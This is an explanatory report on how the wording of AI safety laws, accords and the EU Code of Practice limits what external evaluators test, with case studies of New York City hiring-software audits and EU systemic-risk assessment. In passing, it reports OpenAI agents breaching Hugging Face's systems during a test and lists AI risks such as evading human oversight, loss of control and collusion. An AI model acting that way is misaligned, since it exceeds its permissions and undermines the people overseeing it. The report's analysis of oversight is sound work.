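# How the terms of binding AI commitments shape what external evaluators examine

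## Commitments, evaluators and scope

An external evaluator is a person or body outside an AI company that examines the company's systems or safety practices. Some evaluators test a model directly, looking for dangerous abilities or for behaviour its makers did not want. Others read the company's documents and question its staff to learn whether it does what it has promised. Companies used to arrange these examinations when and how they liked, but legislatures have begun to make them compulsory. A compulsory examination needs written terms. Somebody has to decide its scope, meaning which systems the evaluator will look at, for which risks, over which period and with what evidence, as well as the criteria for judging what the evaluator finds.

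The wording of a commitment matters more if evaluators check only what its terms list than if they treat the terms as a starting point and follow the evidence beyond them.

### Who evaluates, and what can bind a company

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do external evaluations of AI, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that campaigns for outside verification of AI and was quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Several of the best known are non-profits: METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies, among other things, how far AI systems can do research by themselves; SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology; and Transluce. Consulting firms have also entered the field. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would work inside it as embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's.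 Governments evaluate AI models too. New York State launched a testing programme at Binghamton University in November 2026, though its researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

A commitment is binding when someone outside the company can enforce it. Statutes are the clearest example. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to lead enforcement of the state's law on the most capable models, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reported. A court or an agency can also order a single company to hire an outside assessor. Contracts bind the parties that sign them, and treaties bind states, such as those that give nuclear inspectors access to reactors.

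A voluntary code can acquire some of the force of a binding commitment. Companies do not have to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the White House accord of September 2026, the heads of six technology companies promised, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is not linked to a law in this way.

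### How an assurance engagement works

Long before AI, accountants worked out what an outsider needs to vouch for a claim, and their vocabulary fits AI well enough to use here. They call this work an assurance engagement. The *2009 Auditing Handbook* (2009) defines it as an engagement in which a practitioner (the outside professional) expresses a conclusion about how a subject matter compares with criteria, in order to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for that subject matter. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements: three parties, a suitable subject matter, usable criteria, enough relevant evidence, and a written report containing the practitioner's conclusion.

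Suppose an AI company has promised to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. In an audit of that promise, the subject matter is the company's testing over a period such as the past year. The criteria come from the wording of the promise, and the evidence might be test logs, release dates and interviews with the staff who ran the tests. The auditor then concludes that the company did, or did not, keep its promise in all material respects. She doesn't have to consider whether the models can break into computers, because the promise covers only biological weapons. If the promise sets no standard for a good test, she may not have to judge the quality of the tests either.

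The criteria also have to be usable. ICAEW's *The five elements* says a subject matter is appropriate only if someone can evaluate it consistently against the criteria and gather enough evidence about it. This requirement is hard to meet for AI. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. An auditor limited to what she can evaluate consistently will probably find it easier to vouch for a company's record-keeping than for the safety of its models.

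How much evidence is enough? In an engagement that gives reasonable assurance, the kind familiar from audits of company accounts, the auditor decides. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the profession's international standards, treats the sufficiency of evidence as partly a matter of professional judgment that nobody can define with precision. Reasonable assurance is also less than certainty. IAASB's *2021 Handbook Volume 3* (2021) concedes that a properly conducted audit can miss a material misstatement, especially where someone has concealed a fraud through forgery or collusion. (There is a weaker grade, limited assurance, which rests on less evidence.)

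Accountants also sell a similar-looking service called an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks in advance, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the results. IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) states that this is not an audit and that the practitioner expresses no opinion or conclusion in any form. For the company in the example, the agreed check might be whether a dated test report exists for each of ten models released during the year. The practitioner might report that nine of the ten have one, and the reader would then have to decide whether the company had kept its promise.

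Under this standard, the practitioner must decline the engagement if she knows of facts indicating that the procedures are inappropriate for its purpose, and the report must warn that it may not suit any other purpose. Once the engagement letter is signed, she performs the procedures as agreed and can change them only by agreeing amended terms with the client. If the nine reports turned out to be near-copies of one another, an auditor giving reasonable assurance would have to decide whether they were evidence of anything, and would probably investigate further. A practitioner who had agreed to confirm that nine reports exist would have completed the procedure without doing either.

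The choice of engagement determines who controls the effort, but the evaluator is still bound by the criteria. An auditor giving reasonable assurance can spend a month on the biology commitment, but that month's work will be limited to biology.

### Compliance reviews and open-ended evaluations

In a compliance review, the evaluator asks only whether the company met a list of requirements, while an evaluator doing an open-ended evaluation may look for risks that no requirement names. Most real assessments fall between the two, and Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), places them on a scale from broad to specific. Exploratory work is the broadest and investigates possible harms without a fixed list. Structured work goes through a defined taxonomy of harms. Focused work examines a single harm, such as a system's effect on elections, or a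 procedural requirement. Specific work tests one thing against a defined benchmark, metric or rule, and Bogen's examples include verifying a company's claims about its data practices.

The name of a method does not determine whether an evaluation is exploratory or structured in advance. Red teaming, for example, means attacking a system to expose its faults. OpenAI's instructions to the red-teamers of its GPT-4o model included looking for novel risks, whereas the organisers of a public red-teaming exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference structured it around 21 predefined categories. A statute that simply required "red teaming" would permit either approach.

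Bogen distinguishes scope from independence, which she defines as how little control the examined company has over the exercise and over how its results come out. Highly independent evaluators face no constraint on what they ask or how they characterise the answer. By that measure, an outside firm whose client sets the questions has moderate independence at best, however honest its staff. However, in a talk the same year, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) pointed out that people with no relationship to a company often lack the technical access they would need to verify anything about its models. Getting that access usually means accepting the terms of an agreement.

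The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, distinguished three functions of third-party assessment in a 2025 report. Confirmation means checking the developer's own evaluations by rerunning tests, reviewing their design, or assessing whether the results support a safety claim. Robustness means testing the model's safety with methods other than the developer's. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, such as biosecurity specialists to help design a test.

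The Forum classifies "open-ended assessment" under robustness and uses the term to mean that assessors develop and choose their own methods. They may well find unexpected risks, which the Forum counts as a benefit, but the assessment is still aimed at a set of claims about the model's safety. Freedom to choose the method doesn't necessarily include freedom to choose the question, so an evaluator could have complete discretion over how to test a model's knowledge of pathogens but none over whether to test anything else. The Forum's report also excludes regulatory compliance assessments, so its categories describe work that developers commission for their own purposes.

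Breadth has drawbacks. Bogen notes that exploratory work is expensive, that critics can easily call it unrigorous, and that without a standard method it is hard to say whether anyone has done enough of it. The institution running it also has wide freedom to avoid the topics that would embarrass it most, whereas a fixed list of requirements at least makes an omission visible.

### What counts as narrowing

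Narrowing is a reduction in what an evaluator examines or reports, compared with what it would have covered without the commitment's terms. An audit of one metric has been narrowed only if the auditor would otherwise have looked at more. Narrowing is therefore hard to prove, because nobody can observe the evaluation that would have taken place under other terms.

Evaluators sometimes report that they narrowed their own assessments. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio said it reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four days. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio's disclosure is better evidence of narrowing than a brief report alone, because SecureBio knew what it had left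 out.

Terms can narrow an evaluation in three ways. First, the evaluator may ask fewer questions because the engagement covers only the risks named in the statute or contract. Anyone with access to the terms can check for this.

Even when evaluators remain free to ask other questions, they may put less effort into them. A team with two weeks and a list of mandatory tests will probably finish the list first. The IAASB describes a similar danger in financial audits, where auditors are free to do extra work but may give too little thought to whether it is needed if their firm over-emphasises compliance with a very prescriptive method. The terms alone will not reveal this narrowing. Detecting it would require timesheets or working papers, or a similar evaluation done without the list for comparison.

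An evaluator may also report less than it found. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that embedded evaluators have the right to publish their findings, but that the company be able to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. Under his proposal, the company could not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would still be a political and commercial question. An outsider may not be able to tell why a published report contains nothing about cyberattacks. The evaluator might never have been asked about them, might have run out of time, or might have reported findings that the company removed.

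Commitments can also widen scrutiny. Even a short checklist adds some if nobody would otherwise have examined a company, and a commitment can secure access that the company had not given voluntarily. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements that give METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire access to materials including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. The company linked the arrangement to its promises under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is unclear how much the accord contributed, because OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents had breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, wants the law to settle both whether outside evaluation happens and how extensive it is, because he thinks companies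 can currently almost dictate terms to their evaluators. On that view, stricter wording would widen evaluations.

The same law could widen scrutiny at some companies and narrow it at others, depending on what each was doing before. A mandatory checklist might bring auditors into companies that had never admitted any, but it might also give a company that used to invite broad testing a reason to pay only for the checklist. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could easily miss the most consequential sources of risk.

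### The duties in December 2026

Almost no law yet requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to admit an auditor. Illinois is the only American state that does, with annual outside audits of large developers' compliance starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The corresponding laws in California and New York contain no audit requirement, though California has passed legislation on the auditors themselves (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). In Congress, OpenAI backs a bipartisan bill that would embed outside evaluators in frontier companies (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). No federal proposal for mandatory audits had become law when the lawyer Jonathan Tam surveyed them late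 in the year (*United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

| Instrument | Provision on outside scrutiny | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Independent audit of automated hiring tools on a set bias metric | In force | Bogen |
| California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | No audit; safety frameworks and incident reports | In force since January 2026 | Tam |
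| New York RAISE Act | No audit; similar disclosure duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of large developers' compliance | Enacted; audits start 1 January 2028 at the earliest | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and a state registry for AI auditors | Enacted in 2026 | Transparency Coalition |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Outside evaluators embedded in frontier companies | Bill | Broadband Breakfast |
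| EU AI Act | Outside evaluation recommended for large developers | Not a requirement | NPR |
| White House accord | Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Voluntary | NPR |

The only audit duty in the table that already operates concerns hiring software. No developer has yet gone through an Illinois audit, so there are no reports from that regime to compare with the findings of evaluators who worked by invitation. The direct evidence on frontier AI comes from voluntary engagements and from the texts of laws under which no audit has yet taken place. Records of auditors working under enforceable terms for several years come from older regimes, in hiring software, privacy orders, online platforms, pollution control and nuclear safeguards. Auditors in those regimes mostly measured things that change less than a frontier model does.

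## A metric fixed by law: New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's rules for auditing hiring software specify what auditors must measure, which leaves them very little to decide. *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers in the city to screen candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results on their websites. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules, and the law took effect in July 2023. Auditors have since published enough reports to show how they work under this narrow mandate.

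### What the auditor has to calculate

The law covers software that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a ranking, and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defined that phrase narrowly. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights a software score at 40 per cent, an interview at 30 and a written test at 30 therefore needs an audit. If the employer weights all three equally, the same software falls outside the law.

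The audit compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, using categories from a federal workforce report. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants whom the tool moved forward. She then divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group, which gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

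Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, and no group has a higher selection rate than white applicants. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.50, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so under that law the employer can publish the 0.60 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

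Some tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. The auditor of such a tool finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that employers rarely select applicants this way, because they set their own thresholds. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio the audit must report is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 0.16 for men and 0.04 for women, and the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.25.

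The employer then publishes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

### What the calculation leaves out

Age is the plainest omission. The table describes an invented tool that screens 1,000 applicants and advances 490 of them.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Required in the audit? |
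|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Women | 500 | 240 | 48% | 0.96 | Yes |
| Under 40 | 600 | 420 | 70% | 1.00 | No |
| 40 and over | 400 | 70 | 17.5% | 0.25 | No |

The auditor would report a ratio of 0.96 for women, along with the ratios for race and the combined categories. She would not have to report that the tool rejected more than four in five older applicants, or even ask applicants their ages. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a real case in which software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit by sex would have detected little more than the effect of the five-year difference between the cut-offs.

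The rules don't require any test for disability or pregnancy either. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the public comments on the draft rules and traces these gaps partly to industry lobbying.

The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool is good at finding suitable employees. A program that picked candidates at random would be useless for that purpose, but it would score close to 1.00 for every large group and pass the four-fifths rule.

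Small groups can drop out too. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, provided she explains why and still gives the group's size and selection rate. The department's own specimen audit shows what this can do. It lists fourteen combinations of sex and race, and only one has a ratio below 0.8, Native American or Alaska Native women at 0.789. There are 17 of them among more than 2,500 applicants, so an auditor could lawfully have omitted that ratio. (The case for the exclusion is statistical. Had one more of the 17 women advanced, their ratio would have been about 0.90.)

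Applicants who don't state their sex or race are left out of the ratios. The auditor reports how many there are, but not how much they could change the results. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds on this effect. If a group has *a* known applicants, *s* of whom advanced, and *x* people of unknown group all belonged to it, the group's selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). For example, if 48 of 100 known women advanced and the selection rate for men was 0.50, the published ratio for women is 0.96. If another 40 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.26.

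Missing data of this kind affected 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined. Under the bounds just described, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which is still a lot of uncertainty for ratios published to two or three decimal places.

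### Did auditors go further?

The law allowed auditors to test for more than it required, such as age discrimination. The statute says a bias audit "shall include but not be limited to" testing for unequal outcomes across the groups it lists, and the rules require their calculations "at a minimum". Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave much of the method to the auditor, including how she gets access to the algorithm and what evidence she collects.

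Almost no published audits show auditors using that freedom. Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditing firms. Nearly all gave figures only for the categories the law requires.

This is the best evidence from hiring software that auditors do only what the law requires, but it has two weaknesses. Employers have to publish only a summary, so an auditor might have tested for age bias and reported the results only to the client. There is also no set of audits from before the law to compare these with.

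One firm's account of its own practice comes closer to showing a reduction. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a software tool that their auditing company, Eticas, built for Local Law 144. They say the tool tailors the company's broader auditing framework to the law's requirements, which they call a minimum set of tests. Eticas therefore already had a wider method and fitted it to the law's narrower terms. But the paper describes a product for employers who want to comply, and a client paying for compliance gives an auditor little reason to add tests. Eticas may do broader work for clients who ask for it.

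A few auditors did more. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practitioners who audit under the law, sets out criteria drawn partly from the statute and partly from their experience of assessing risk. They consider mathematical testing alone insufficient. Some reports by DCI Consulting Group, one of the busiest auditors in the sample, gave results at several selection thresholds. This modest extension repeats the same ratio at different thresholds, but it addresses one of the problems described above.

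The audits often got even this narrow calculation wrong. In 54 per cent of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the definition because the divisor is supposed to be the highest rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups were eligible to be the comparison group. The rules also allow invented "test data" where an employer has too little real data, and some auditors took this as permission to generate applicants' scores with a random-number function, which produces ratios that don't measure the tool.

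The interviews in *Auditing Work* suggest that auditors' own preferences only partly explain why they stop at the required metric. In late 2023 Groves and colleagues spoke to 16 experts and practitioners working under the law, and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Key terms were so unclear that auditors, vendors and employers decided in practice what the law meant. Auditors also had serious trouble getting data they thought they needed, which is likely when the employer hires the auditor but the vendor that built the tool holds the training data, as is usual. Some auditors may therefore stop at the metric because they can't get the data to go further, though 16 interviews held a few months into a new regime can't establish how often that happens.

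### Audits that never appeared

Employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them don't commission an audit at all. To find out how often employers published audit reports or notices, Wright, Muenster and colleagues recruited 155 students for *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that a tool would assess them.

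Outsiders can't tell how many of the 95 per cent of employers without a published audit broke the law, a predicament that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer may not use this kind of hiring software, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the result to itself.

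Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. A different employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. The law's definition of a covered tool depends on how an employer describes its own decision-making, so two companies can use identical software and only one of them will need an audit. The pattern fits that definition, though few employers replied and nobody checked their answers.

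Withheld audits matter more for the question of narrowing, because there an auditor did the work. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* had a very different impression of the market. They thought that many tools, possibly most, violated the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories. They can't prove that employers filtered out the bad results, but the two sets of evidence are hard to reconcile otherwise. (Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger sample, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. An audit can contain more than twenty ratios, so this is less of a conflict than it looks.)

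Here the employer, not the auditor, narrows what the public sees. The auditor does not have to send the report to the city, and the city keeps no central collection of reports.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined the city department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The audit found enforcement "ineffective", with poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

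The Comptroller's audit provides strong evidence that enforcement is weak but almost none about the scope of bias audits, because an inspector can check whether an employer has posted its audit without learning whether the auditor looked at age. The department had most trouble identifying violations where employers disclosed no use of AI and posted no audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Wright and colleagues could not determine the legal position of these employers either. More inspectors would help with employers that hide a covered tool, but could do little about those that have actually changed the weight they give their criteria to escape the law's definition.

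### Is a fixed metric worth having?

There is a reasonable case for fixing the metric by law. IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144* calls specifying the definitions, standards and outputs of an audit "a herculean task", and New York avoided much of it by borrowing a calculation from federal guidelines on hiring. To do the calculation, an auditor needs a list of applicants with their sex, their race and the tool's result for each, but doesn't need to see inside the model. That should keep the price down, which matters if the law is to reach employers who would never pay for an open-ended investigation.

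A common formula also lets outsiders check the auditors. Gerchick and colleagues could combine audits from 11 firms into one dataset and spot an impossible ratio without inside knowledge, because the rules defined how the ratio should be calculated. If each firm had investigated whatever it thought important, the individual reports might well have been more informative, but nobody could have combined them.

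The law has also led to audits that would not otherwise exist. Wright and colleagues criticize the law harshly, but they credit it with making some employers measure what their tools do and with creating a market for auditors.

I find the argument from existence stronger than the argument from comparability.

The rules let employers pool their data, so a reader often can't tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that posted it. Audits also used different comparison groups, as the ratios above 1 show. Similar figures from two employers can therefore measure different things.

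People can also read more into a narrow metric than it measures. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. News outlets reported that employers would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist. A 58-year-old job seeker couldn't have learned from such claims whether the software was biased against older applicants, because the law doesn't require audits to test for age bias.

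The choice of metric gives employers a reason to hide the result. A federal investigator or a plaintiff's lawyer would want the impact ratio, and publishing it doesn't protect an employer from either. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a year of violations at $547,500 and argue that a discrimination suit could cost far more. They suggest that a better law would set a minimum acceptable ratio and define covered tools by their purpose, regardless of how much weight an employer claims to give them.

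Legislators could also expand what the law requires audits to measure. Gerchick and colleagues want audits to cover disability, pregnancy and age, and to measure disparities across the whole range of scores. This would fix known omissions, but not address forms of discrimination that nobody had thought to list. It would also require collecting more personal data from applicants, many of whom already decline to state their race or sex.

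That last limit is more serious for frontier AI than for hiring. New York could adopt a ratio that employers and regulators had used for years and calculate it from decisions that tools had already made about real people. A legislature that wanted to fix a measurement for a model's ability to help with a biological attack would have no such ratio to adopt, and it would have no record of outcomes to use unless such attacks had already happened.

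## Lists of named risks in the EU Code of Practice

New York's law prescribes a calculation, while the European Union gives AI companies a list of risks and leaves them to find the tests. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to such models. A code of practice names four systemic risks that a company must assess every time.

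The list is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign may show by other means that it complies with the Act. Even for a company that signs, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance under the Code's stated objectives, so the Commission can still ask for more.

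### From the list to the tests

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. The company worries that the model might help criminals attack a power grid, and that it might harm the mental health of lonely people who talk to it for hours a day.

A company that signs the Code must treat four listed risks as systemic risks of its model, even if it considers one of them far-fetched. They are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks and accidents; loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; and harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

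Mental health can be included only through a longer process, set out in Measure 2.1 of the chapter. The company first compiles a list of candidate risks from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. An appendix gives examples that the company must draw on, including public mental health, privacy, discrimination, the environment and the concentration of power. The company must also consider past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

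The company then decides which candidate risks are systemic, using three essential characteristics listed in the appendix. The risk must be "specific to high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. A mental health risk could easily fail the first criterion. The company might argue that people also became attached to older, weaker chatbots, so the harm has little to do with high-impact capabilities. A more cautious company might keep the risk on its list because a more capable model makes a more absorbing companion. Both arguments are reasonable, and the company makes the decision itself, although it must describe to the AI Office how it identified risks.

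For every risk it identifies, the company must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, run evaluations of the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the company drops mental health from the list, the chapter requires none of this work for it.

The Code also allows less strict criteria for risks that a company adds to the four named ones. For each named risk, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A company that wanted to limit its costs would therefore have reason to add few risks and to measure them less strictly than the named four.

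### Words that widen and words that narrow

The Code of Practice contains terms meant to stop companies from treating its list of risks as complete. It defines "including", which appears throughout the chapter, as introducing a minimum rather than a full set. Companies must also interpret the text in light of its purpose and resolve doubts about the risk appendix in good faith, based on the probability and severity of harm.

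The chapter also lists risk *sources*: 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and 10 propensities (behavioural tendencies), such as colluding with other AI systems. These can bring new concerns into an assessment without anyone amending the list of four risks, although companies don't have to assess each source as a separate risk. For example, in its published answers on AI agents, the European Commission points companies to the entries on autonomy, tool use and interaction with other systems. It describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

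The Code most plainly widens what evaluators examine in Measure 3.2, which requires evaluations to include "open-ended testing of the model to improve the understanding of the systemic risk". Testers should look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is a duty to explore that New York's auditors do not have.

But the duty covers only the risk under analysis, because it refers to "the systemic risk" and a company goes through this part of the chapter separately for each risk it has identified. Testers working on cyber offence must look for ways of attacking computers that nobody had anticipated, but they need not look for harms outside cyber offence.

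The chapter does cover cases where testers come across other risks. If a tester noticed the model encouraging a user's delusions, the company would have to consider that information when it compiles candidate risks. This could then lead to a full assessment, but the tester would have to notice the behavior by accident, since no one had the job of looking for it.

The narrowness is partly deliberate. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting say they wrote for only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs feared that hundreds of models would soon pass that threshold. They asked the Commission to clarify that the obligations apply only to risks specific to frontier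 capabilities. That would spare smaller companies a heavy process, but it would also make it harder to cover a widespread harm that ordinary models cause too.

### Outside evaluators under Appendix 3.5

Appendix 3.5 requires companies to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management, and the company must not control their conclusions.

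They are also supposed to get adequate access to the model, where appropriate in a version with few or no safety restrictions, along with computing power, staff and information. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods, five times as long as SecureBio said it got with OpenAI's Astra.

The Code's first draft would have required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", possibly by the AI Office, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final text is more detailed and ties the outside evaluation to "the systemic risk", so the required evaluation covers only the risks on the company's own list. In the example, the company must find outside experts on cyberattacks. It needs an outside expert on mental health only if it has already identified mental health as a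 systemic risk of its model, and Appendix 3.5 doesn't require the cyber experts to assess whether the company was right to leave it out.

The required qualifications probably reinforce this. An evaluator needs "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk", which suits a team of virologists or security researchers better than a group good at noticing problems nobody has named. The AI Office has since held a workshop on these qualifications and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

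A company can do without outside evaluators in two situations.

One is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. The reference must be a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or one that has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The company must know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to satisfy three conditions:

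- The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks, both of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. Minor increases don't count if they leave the risk materially unchanged.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

This exemption makes sense for a cheaper or slightly revised version of an existing model. A new flagship will usually beat its predecessors on the benchmarks and so won't qualify. But the company itself decides whether a new model is exempt, before any outsider has tested it, and must justify the comparison to the AI Office.

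The company is also exempt if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The search must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and the company must treat the lack of an outside evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption will probably matter most for risks the Code doesn't name. Specialist organisations already test models for biological and cyber risks, and the Commission is paying for more such tests, but a company that added a novel risk to its list might find no one qualified to evaluate it.

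Timing also limits the role of external evaluators. Appendix 3 applies to the full assessment, which a company must complete at least before it puts a model on the market. The "lighter-touch" evaluations it can use during development don't have to meet the appendix's standards, so they don't require an external evaluator. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and an evaluator who arrives shortly before release may be too late to examine the period when such accidents happen.

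Measure 3.5 separately requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' written reasoning where it exists and the versions with the fewest safety restrictions. The "similarly safe" exemption applies here too. Each company chooses the evaluators using criteria it has published. It may not retaliate against them for what they test or publish if they meet five conditions, such as not misusing personal data and following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

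The five conditions do not require the evaluator to study only the risk for which the company gave access. A researcher admitted to study manipulation could apparently publish findings about mental health and keep her protection. On paper, this makes Measure 3.5 the broader of the two mandates, although a company could still use its selection criteria to favour applicants whose research interests don't threaten it.

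### What existing tests cover

If a list of risks influences what evaluators measure, tests should concentrate on the risks it names. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how closely popular tests matched the Code's taxonomy at about the time the Commission published it.

The researchers studied benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They picked five in common use from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. They left out tests of pure coding and mathematics. The six benchmarks had 194,955 questions, too many for people to read, so the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. Experts classified 597 questions by hand to check the labels. Agreement between the model and the experts was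 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

Most of the questions had little to do with catastrophe. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for a tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, and 31.2 per cent for unreliable performance (a question can count under both). No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or automate AI research.

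The researchers then decided which capabilities and propensities belonged to each of the four named risks, and added up the questions.

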